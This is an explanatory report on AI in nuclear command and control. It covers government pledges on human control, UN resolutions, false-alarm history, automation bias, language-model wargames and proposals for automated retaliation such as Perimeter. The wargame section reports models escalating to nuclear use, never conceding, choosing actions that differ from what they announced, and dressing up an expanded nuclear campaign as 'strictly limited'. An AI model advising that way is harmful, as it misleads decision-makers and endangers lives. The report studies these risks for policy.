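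By October 2025 Russia was also objecting to the term "human control", even without the adjective. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate argued that states share no understanding of that term or even of "artificial intelligence", so any commitment using them would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

Russia's criticism has some merit. Tianjiao Jiang has a similar concern but wants governments to negotiate a definition, whereas Russia concluded that the whole initiative was premature. Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", also has no definition in international law.

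### The nuclear clause in summit texts

The United States tried to spread the wider commitment through a declaration on military AI. The draft it published in February 2023 contained a nuclear clause based on the joint paper. The version it opened for endorsement that November omitted the clause, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. One likely reason for the cut is that nearly all the potential endorsers have no nuclear weapons. By endorsing the clause, they would have approved a way of managing weapons that some of them want to abolish.

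The clause appeared again in September 2024, in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul on the responsible use of military AI. The document calls it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, Britain and France. China and Russia did not. The Arms Control Association's factsheet lists Pakistan as an endorser but not India.

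China did not endorse the blueprint, but Xi affirmed the Lima statement only two months later. This sequence fits a government that would accept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but not a commitment about the systems around that decision. However, the blueprint also covers many other military uses of AI, and Beijing may have disliked any of those passages.

Geopolitechs reported that both the United States and China declined to join the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in early 2026. The United States had used earlier summits to promote its own nuclear wording, but by then it had stopped backing the process.

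### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. Russia and the United States opposed it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

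In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm and implement this control, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked these states to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

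The demand applies to whole systems, not only to decisions or critical actions, so in that respect it is wider than any of the national statements. Yet "oversight" might require only a human on the loop. It is also unclear whom the second request addresses, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses "nuclear-weapon States" for just five countries. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the request does not apply to them.

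Britain, France and the United States complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They did not object to human control, and restated their own commitment to it in the next sentence. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and omits the uses that interest militaries most, such as sorting missile-warning data.

Some other governments had similar reservations. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India also abstained, arguing against stigmatizing a technology as a whole and saying that the subject needed more discussion. Australia and Switzerland voted in favor but wanted more on how AI might reduce nuclear risk. The Swiss delegate added that the text did not address what is distinctive about ensuring human control in the nuclear field, which is close to Russia's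 complaint about definitions.

Russia also objected to the forum, wanting talks on AI in nuclear systems to take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. There is a practical case for this, since those states know how their command systems work and will not describe them to the whole Assembly. It said it was counterproductive to separate the subject from the rest of strategic stability, meaning the wider balance of forces that affects whether any state has a reason to strike first. But discussing them together would tie a fairly simple promise to decades-old disputes over missile defense and arsenal sizes.

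The American vote on the nuclear text also reflected a wider objection to global governance of AI. The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, but it opposed the broader one that the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained, so their difficulty was with the nuclear text.

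Mexico had already softened the draft to win votes. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back". *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, likewise describes a cautious move toward reducing risk, held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

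That divide was just as clear a year later, on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

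### The 2026 treaty review

The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a better place for a joint commitment, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all take part as members of the treaty. The conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome document. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that the chair could not get consensus even after cutting the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

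Because the conference could not agree on basics, we can infer little from its failure about what its members think of AI. The failure did leave the American, French and Russian statements as separate national reports, each with its own wording. An agreement would still not have covered India and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty.

### How much the seven states agree on

None of the seven states has claimed a right to let a machine decide on nuclear war, and each has said something that is hard to reconcile with doing so. This agreement includes pairs of rivals that agree on little else about nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association calls it a "broad but loose consensus".

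The agreement gets thinner with any system short of an automatic launch. Suppose software sent mobile missile launchers out of their bases whenever it detected signs of an attack:

- India's 2026 statement would seem to require a person to decide, since dispersing the launchers is a decision "regarding nuclear weapons".
- The Lima statement would not apply, because nobody would have decided to use a weapon.
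- The British, French and American commitment would apply only if dispersal counted as critical to carrying out a later order.
- Russia could point to the officer who approved the software's instructions in advance.
- Pakistan's own statement covers only decisions on use, so it would have to look to the Seoul blueprint.

These governments could all truthfully say that they support human control and still disagree about whether the system was acceptable. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that states broadly agree on keeping humans in nuclear decision-making but have not specified which actions need human oversight. Some may mean a human in the loop, while others mean a human on the loop. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications for command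 and control, while the American term is much broader.

Like the Biden–Xi statement in Lima, the promise has required little of these governments so far, and Perry World House notes that they have not formally committed to renounce an algorithm that launches weapons on its own. There would be better evidence of a norm if a state gave up a system it wanted or answered a rival's questions about one. The 2025 resolution offered an easy way to answer such questions to a limited extent, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Their stated reasons differed enough that the vote does not show that they reject the principle itself.

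There is a shared norm against letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, but not yet one on machines that inform a leader's decision or carry out the order. Only Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan have endorsed wording that covers such machines, and none of the four has published a list of the actions it considers critical.

The nuclear powers have hardly begun to discuss the difference. According to the Future of Life Institute, a dialogue among experts from the five treaty-recognized nuclear states, begun in 2009, did not cover AI in nuclear weapons as of early 2025. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. Russia says the nuclear-armed states are the right ones to discuss the matter, so the other four treaty-recognized states could start by asking what Moscow means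 by a "decisive role".

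## AI that warns and advises, and whether the person still decides

The seven governments that endorse human control over nuclear weapons have said little about how much of a leader's information may come from software. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) expects the amount to grow. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). He also promised that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, and repeated the 2022 sentence about a human "in the loop". AI can speed up decisions and remain subordinate to human authority only if the president, or the officers who brief the president, can still find out when the software is wrong.

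### What is in use and what is planned

Cotton described AI in nuclear command mostly as something to prepare for. He said STRATCOM needed computing platforms that worked at several levels of classification and data scientists who understood AI, and that there was a "gap" to bridge before nuclear systems could adopt the technology. He had told a 2024 conference that the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernize NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Cotton expected AI to help combine nuclear and conventional operations and speed up data-sharing with allies. He also wanted research on how errors might cascade between systems.

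Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the 2025 nominee to succeed Cotton, was more reserved. In his written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he named a new airborne command post and a new satellite communications system as examples of progress in modernizing NC3, but linked neither to AI. He wanted to make missile warning more accurate by adding real-time data from "non-traditional" sensors. The need to combine that extra data probably explains part of AI's appeal.

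The committee's questions also show that responsibility for the warning system is awkwardly divided. US Space Command runs the sensors and the system that merges their data, but STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. If the merging software developed a fault, STRATCOM would have to answer for software that Space Command operates.

Machines have filtered warning data since the Cold War. Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, notes that early missile-warning radars used automatic processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns. By the 1970s, US satellites could automatically distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from its background. The Federation of American Scientists memo reports that "simpler forms of AI" are already used in early-warning sensors, but it names no system, so the phrase may refer partly to this older kind of pattern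 recognition.

| Use | Publicly known status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of launches | In service | Agahi |
| "Simpler forms of AI" in warning sensors | In service, no system named | Federation of American Scientists |
| Cybersecurity for NC3 | Work under way in 2026 | Scharre and Depp |
| Filter for false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
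| Joint analysis of satellite, radar and intelligence data | Plans announced by September 2026 | Agahi |
| Decision support for nuclear commanders | A stated aim, no named program | Hays |

Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the "critical decision nodes" of nuclear command. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work.

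Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from this. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* reports that no country's specific uses of AI in nuclear command are publicly known. The government has not published the error rates of its warning software or the instructions officers follow when they doubt it.

AI may also enter nuclear operations through conventional military programs. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance data, and the Air Force is building a network that uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. The network is not formally part of nuclear operations, but Hays thinks its pattern recognition could support them. Nuclear commanders might then end up using software trained and tested for a different job, in which a false alarm does much less harm.

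### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training exercise and had somehow got into an operational computer. Officers contacted the radar and satellite sites directly, learned that the sensors had detected nothing, and called off the alert.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment inserted false missile counts into messages to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. But the counts kept changing, the screens at different posts did not match, and the sensors showed no attack. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

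On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge the warning before ground radars could detect any missiles. He knew that the satellite system was new and thought that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

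Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack. A realistic exercise imitates everything the sensors would report in an attack, so only someone who looks beyond that data can recognize it as an exercise. A program that read the contaminated computer would have been fooled, but one with its own connection to the radars might have noticed, as the officers did, that the radar data didn't match the alarm.

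In both American cases, officers could get evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Petrov had no such evidence in time and relied on a general idea of what an attack would look like. Agahi notes that AI could look for unusual patterns that point to a malfunction. Erratic missile counts are one such pattern, so software might have helped in 1980. It is harder to see how software trained only on sensor data could have reasoned, as Petrov did, about what the United States would plausibly do.

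### How likely an alarm is to be real

Petrov's doubt has a mathematical basis. When an event is very rare, most alarms are false even if the warning system is very accurate.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, or about one attack in 2,700 years. Suppose also that a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once in 27 years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real system's performance.

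Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be real, or 1%. In symbols:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099

If another sensor were just as accurate and failed for entirely unrelated reasons, both would give a false alarm on the same quiet day only once in 100 million days (0.0001 × 0.0001). Over the same period, both would sound the alarm for about 100 real attacks and one false one, so a joint alarm would be real about 99% of the time. However, if officers required both alarms, the share of attacks missed would rise from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

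The benefit disappears quickly if the sensors share a flaw. In the table, each sensor's accuracy stays the same, but the proportion of false alarms with a common cause, such as a contaminated computer, varies.

| Evidence | False alarms on quiet days | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, no shared flaw | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | About 1 in 1 million | 50% |
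| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | About 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors, all false alarms shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The main danger of using AI to merge warning data is that it can introduce a flaw shared by all the sensors. Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, but if one program interprets both, its mistakes affect both. Even if a shared flaw caused only one in a hundred false alarms, the chance that an alarm from both sensors was real could fall from near certainty to about 50%. If the chance of a real attack on a given day were one in a million, and the program invented an attack on one quiet day in 100,000, an alarm would be real only about 9% of the time, however independent the sensors were.

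In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) recommends that leaders always be able to check AI against independent sources, and suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. Different training data would help, but perhaps less than it seems, because no country has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to rely on tests and simulations, and separate teams could easily make the same wrong assumptions about what an attack looks like.

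The calculation is also the best argument for better software. If a machine-learning filter cut a single sensor's false alarms by 90%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%. That is a large improvement, but a truly independent sensor would add much more.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a president in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000, an alarm from the original single sensor would be real about 91% of the time. The president's political judgment would affect the conclusion far more than a modest improvement in the sensor. Agahi points out that AI may lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

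That judgment can itself depend on software. A language model's summary of intelligence reports might make an attack look imminent, and the president might then treat a sensor alarm as confirmation. If the reports drew on the same sensor data, the president would be counting the same evidence twice. An enemy or a third party could also plant false information. Shanahan warns of fabricated recordings of political or military leaders and of disinformation written to distort the signs that analysts watch for.

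### Would a person catch the mistake?

A system can satisfy the human-control rule and still leave the person with little to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader, who is in the loop but has no other information. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, deferring to the machine can in effect move a person from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

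Psychologists have measured this automation bias in experiments. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. This last result is the most troubling for nuclear warning, because it suggests that access to independent evidence may not be enough to prevent such errors.

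In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied a security decision by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more likely to over-rely on AI.

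Neither experiment tested serving officers in a nuclear warning center. Officers there work in teams, follow checklists and know the history of false alarms, which should make them more skeptical than a member of the public answering a survey. But they also face far more stress and have much less time. An officer who had seen many false alarms could also be biased in the opposite direction and dismiss a real warning.

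In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The case shows how hard it is to assign blame between people and machines. Hays cites it as a warning about automation that leaves too little time for deliberation. But the Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Crew members reported that it was descending toward them, so greater trust in the display might have saved the passengers.

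The other case is a strike during the 2026 war with Iran that hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents it as an example of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. If that intelligence was wrong, better software would not have prevented the strike unless someone had also corrected the data.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

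A warning filter has the fairly narrow task of determining whether an object is a missile. A language model could go further and advise on what an enemy intends or how a president should respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of how such models reason about these questions.

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation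 occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the replacement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The table gives each model's results as a share of the times it played.

| Model | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
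|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, through accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time.

The effect of a deadline is the most important result for nuclear advice. Twelve of the games had a fixed end point, and nine were open-ended. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75% of its games against other models. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

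A president facing a missile warning always has a deadline. If the Pentagon tested an advisory model in unhurried exercises, it might learn little about how the model would advise a president who had only a few minutes to decide. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. To isolate the effect of the deadline, researchers would need to run the same crisis with and without a time limit.

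The models' written reasoning also suggests that people could have trouble spotting bad advice. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn before its deadline and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. The wording might have reassured an adviser with two minutes to read the recommendation. An accident in the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

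Caveats in a model's output were not a reliable safeguard either. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that an opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. The opponent's next move ended in all-out nuclear war. Officers could take such caveats as evidence of careful analysis when the caveats had not changed the recommendation.

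Payne summarizes earlier experiments, from 2024, that had similar results. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the framing of the scenario had a large effect. Those models are now several generations old, and companies have also replaced the ones Payne tested, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

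The design of these games gives stronger reasons not to treat them as forecasts. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states, simplified forces and conditions for winning. The instructions described some leaders as inclined to take risks and said to some players that their opportunity might not come again. The models played the leader, and nobody would die if they launched, while a real system would more likely advise a staff officer, who could reject its suggestion. Payne had no group of people play the same games, so the study cannot show how much more often the models used nuclear weapons than human players would have.

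A model that plays aggressively in a game may still be a good analyst. A staff might even use it to argue the enemy's side in an exercise, where surprising moves are useful. But the games give reason to doubt that a model's restraint in one setting will carry over to another, so models need much more testing before anyone lets one recommend a response to an attack.

### How AI could improve the decision

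The case for AI is that people already have to interpret a large amount of data in a few minutes, and they make mistakes. Higgins argues that software could present the relevant information quickly and accurately, leaving more time for the decision. For example, a program could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, a check that Agahi describes. If it could identify a false alarm in seconds, the president might not have to join an emergency conference.

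AI could also give the president better reasons to wait. After an attack, Hays writes, it might combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to quickly estimate which US forces had survived. A president who knew that the submarines were safe would have less reason to fire the silo missiles before warheads arrived, and would know more when deciding whether to stop. Other software could detect jamming and reroute messages around damaged links. This would directly strengthen human control, because a president whose messages do not get through cannot order a launch or end one.

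AI could also improve control over the weapons themselves. The military continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble, drug misuse or security violations. Lin suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI could search the many incoming records and flag cases for a person to review. It might also help confirm people's identities at a weapons site by recognizing how they walk. Most of the flagged cases would probably be false alarms, for the same reason that most missile alarms are false, but reviewers would have time to check them.

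Shanahan accepts much of this, and lists more consistent detection, better monitoring of arms control agreements and safer, more reliable warheads among the possible benefits. He objects to software that greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in launching, because he thinks the risks to stability probably outweigh the gains. Scharre and Depp have likewise argued since 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. None of them proposes keeping AI out of the nuclear enterprise entirely.

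The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to use the minutes that software saves. Suppose the president has six minutes to decide and faster analysis frees two more. The president would have a third more time to think, but only if commanders left the rest of the procedure unchanged. They could instead use the two minutes to start the conference later, ask for more sensor data or add more options to the briefing. Cotton's promise to "accelerate" decisions does not specify how the saved time would be used. A simple solution would be a written rule reserving it for assessment and deliberation.

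Even then, the benefit would depend on a country's nuclear forces and launch plans. Lin notes that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster or make a mistaken warning more likely, and that a mistaken warning is most dangerous to a country that plans to launch before warheads arrive. A country without vulnerable silo missiles would have less need to act on a warning, so it could tolerate more software errors. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo missiles.

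### Which uses leave room for judgment

Lin also lists six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky, and the case for a use is stronger the more of them it meets. Mistakes should have minor consequences, industry should have experience with something similar, people should have time to review the output, and there should be a clear way to tell whether the output was right. The rest of the system should work without the AI, and there should be a way to limit the damage if the AI fails.

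The table applies four of the conditions to five possible uses. Lin discusses several of these uses, but some of the entries are inferences.

| Use | Cost of a mistake | Time for review | Way to test the answer | Works without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting part failures | Usually small | Days | Inspect the part | Yes |
| Flagging staff for review | Moderate | Days | Investigate the case | Yes |
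| Planning targets in peacetime | High | Weeks or months | Partly, by calculation | Yes |
| Filtering missile tracks | Extreme | Minutes | Past launches, but no real attack | Only if officers still get unfiltered data |
| Advising on enemy intent in a crisis | Extreme | Minutes | None at the time | Only if staff keep practicing |

Maintenance is the easiest case, and crisis advice is the hardest. Missile filtering falls in between because developers can test it against thousands of ordinary launches and officers can keep the unfiltered data. But that data protects them only if someone is responsible for looking at it. If the military cut analysts because the filter worked well, officers would still have the data but too few people to check it in a crisis.

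Leaders receiving advice in a crisis at least need to know which parts came from a machine. Shanahan would require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. This may be difficult because a report can pass through several offices before it reaches STRATCOM, and each may rewrite it. The disclosure would have to stay attached to each claim, so that a briefer could see when two apparently separate reports came from the same model.

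AI agents would be harder still to keep in an advisory role. Shanahan expects that directing an advanced agent toward a task will be much easier than enforcing a list of things it must never do. An agent with permission to gather sensor data might also change a setting or send a request to another system. Giving it access only to copies of the data would be safer than instructing it not to change the originals.

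Hays recommends independent audits and designs that let commanders understand why a system reached its conclusion, though he concedes that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Lin is more doubtful about explanations. Machine learning finds statistical patterns, so it may identify the data that influenced a result without explaining what caused the event. An officer assessing a missile warning may learn more from telephoning a radar site than from reading a long explanation on the screen.

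The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes testing human control by having operators work with the software in conditions as close as possible to real use, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and by simulating attacks on the system. Such a test could include planted errors, in which the software reports an attack with high confidence but other evidence contradicts it. STRATCOM could then measure how often officers caught the error and how long they took. If they usually missed it, or caught it only after the president's time to decide had run out, requiring their approval would provide little protection.

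## Why a state might want to automate retaliation

People in the chain of command can catch a false alarm, but an enemy can also kill them or cut their communications. A government that fears this might want to automate retaliation. Jake Sullivan's remarks in Lima suggested that no government would want to do so in the near term. If none ever would, the pledges of human control prohibit something that no government wants to do.

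### The logic of a launch that no one can stop

Strategists call an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces "decapitation". An attacker who expects it to work has less retaliation to fear and so more reason to strike first. If a machine would fire back anyway, killing or isolating the leaders gains the attacker much less.

Automation could also make a threat more believable. A leader who survives an attack may see no point in retaliating, since it would save nobody at home. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a third country has even less reason to follow through, because the enemy could retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will probably win. A computer that launches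 under fixed conditions is a similar commitment, because it does not account for the consequences unless it is programmed to. The commitment is never quite complete, because people have to build the system, turn it on and choose not to override it.

A small calculation shows what the chance of retaliation does to an attacker's choice. Suppose that in a crisis the attacker values an unanswered first strike at +1 and a strike followed by retaliation at −9, compared with not attacking. If r is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worth:

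(1 − r) × 1 − r × 9 = 1 − 10r

An attack is therefore worthwhile whenever r is below 10%. If the attacker thinks that decapitation would leave a 5% chance of retaliation, the strike is worth +0.5. If automation raises the chance to 50%, the strike is worth −4, and the attacker is deterred. Raising the chance further, to 95%, would not change the decision. A country with submarines that would survive a first strike is already likely enough to retaliate that it can deter the attack without automation.

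The machine might also launch when nobody has attacked. It lowers the total risk of nuclear war only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than the yearly chance of a false launch. The figures below are again illustrative, and the totals ignore the tiny chance of both events in one year.

| Country and system | Attack risk without it | Attack risk with it | False launch risk | Total risk with it |
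|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable forces, reliable system | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Vulnerable forces, unreliable system | 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Secure submarines, reliable system | 0.2% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 0.29% |

The same reliable system cuts the vulnerable country's risk by 70% and raises the secure country's risk by nearly 50%. In practice, no government could know its system's false launch rate, because one false launch in 1,000 years is too rare to measure by running the system and waiting.

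### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building a machine that could retaliate on its own. In the early 1980s it considered letting a computer alone order retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday*. In an interview transcript from the National Security Archive, a Soviet specialist named Surikov says that well-informed leaders did not believe their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. He says this was the main reason Soviet planning relied on preemption, or striking an enemy that is about to attack.

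The Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker. The officers were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining missiles. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button.

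In these accounts, officers take the last step, but it is unclear how free they were to refuse. They would have had little information beyond the sensor results and the loss of contact with Moscow.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a fully automatic version also existed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarize what several of them told a Pentagon contractor. General Danilevich said the military had explored sensors that would launch the command rockets automatically, but stopped the work after finding them too dangerous and unreliable. Others said the military did deploy the automatic trigger, to be activated only during crises. These are recollections of a secret program, and no public document settles which account is correct. RAND treats a false attack warning from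 Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

Activating the system only in a crisis would greatly reduce the time in which it could fail. If it had a 1% chance of a false launch in a year of continuous use, the chance in one week would be about 0.02%. The true figure would probably be higher, because communications are most likely to break down in a crisis.

Two of Perimeter's developers, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said its purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who sees a missile warning and fears losing the ability to respond has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether anything landed. On this account, the system made a launch on a false alarm less likely, and it could do so even if the Americans didn't know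 it existed. A system meant to deter an enemy works only if the enemy knows about it, as the film *Dr. Strangelove* illustrates with its doomsday machine.

Russia has apparently kept Perimeter. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had improved.

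If officers in a bunker make the final choice, Perimeter may be compatible with most of the pledges. Russia could say that those officers play the "decisive role" it described to the 2026 treaty review. The Lima statement, to which Russia is not a party, would also seem to allow this, since a human decides on use. The US rule is harder to satisfy because it covers the actions that inform a decision, and Perimeter would rely on sensors alone to establish that an attack had happened.

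### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in nuclear education for the US Air Force, proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own. Their article, republished by Air University as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, argues that new Russian and Chinese weapons shorten the time the president has to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles flying low on indirect routes might destroy command posts before anyone noticed them.

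Lowther and McGiffin's solution was to have the president approve a response to each kind of attack in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

Perimeter required both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, before any had landed. A false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 could have triggered such a system, but would not have met Perimeter's conditions.

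The article is more tentative than its title. AI is the last of the four options it presents, after mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, a policy of attacking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and nuclear weapons stationed near adversaries' borders to push those adversaries into arms control talks. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI has failed often, and that no program could learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way programs learned the board game Go. They write that their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chooses.

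Michael Horowitz, who later helped draft Directive 3000.09, gave Field three objections to automating retaliation: automation bias, the lack of real attacks to train on, and the United States' ability to retaliate later with forces that survived. Lowther and McGiffin reply to the last point that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first. That is true, but an automatic launch wouldn't stop the incoming warheads either. It helps only if the attacker knows about it beforehand and decides not to strike.

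O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the threat that Lowther and McGiffin describe. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so the president would have more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. For decades, submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington from near the coast. O'Brien does not discuss the hypersonic cruise missiles that are the basis for the six-minute figure and the best evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's case.

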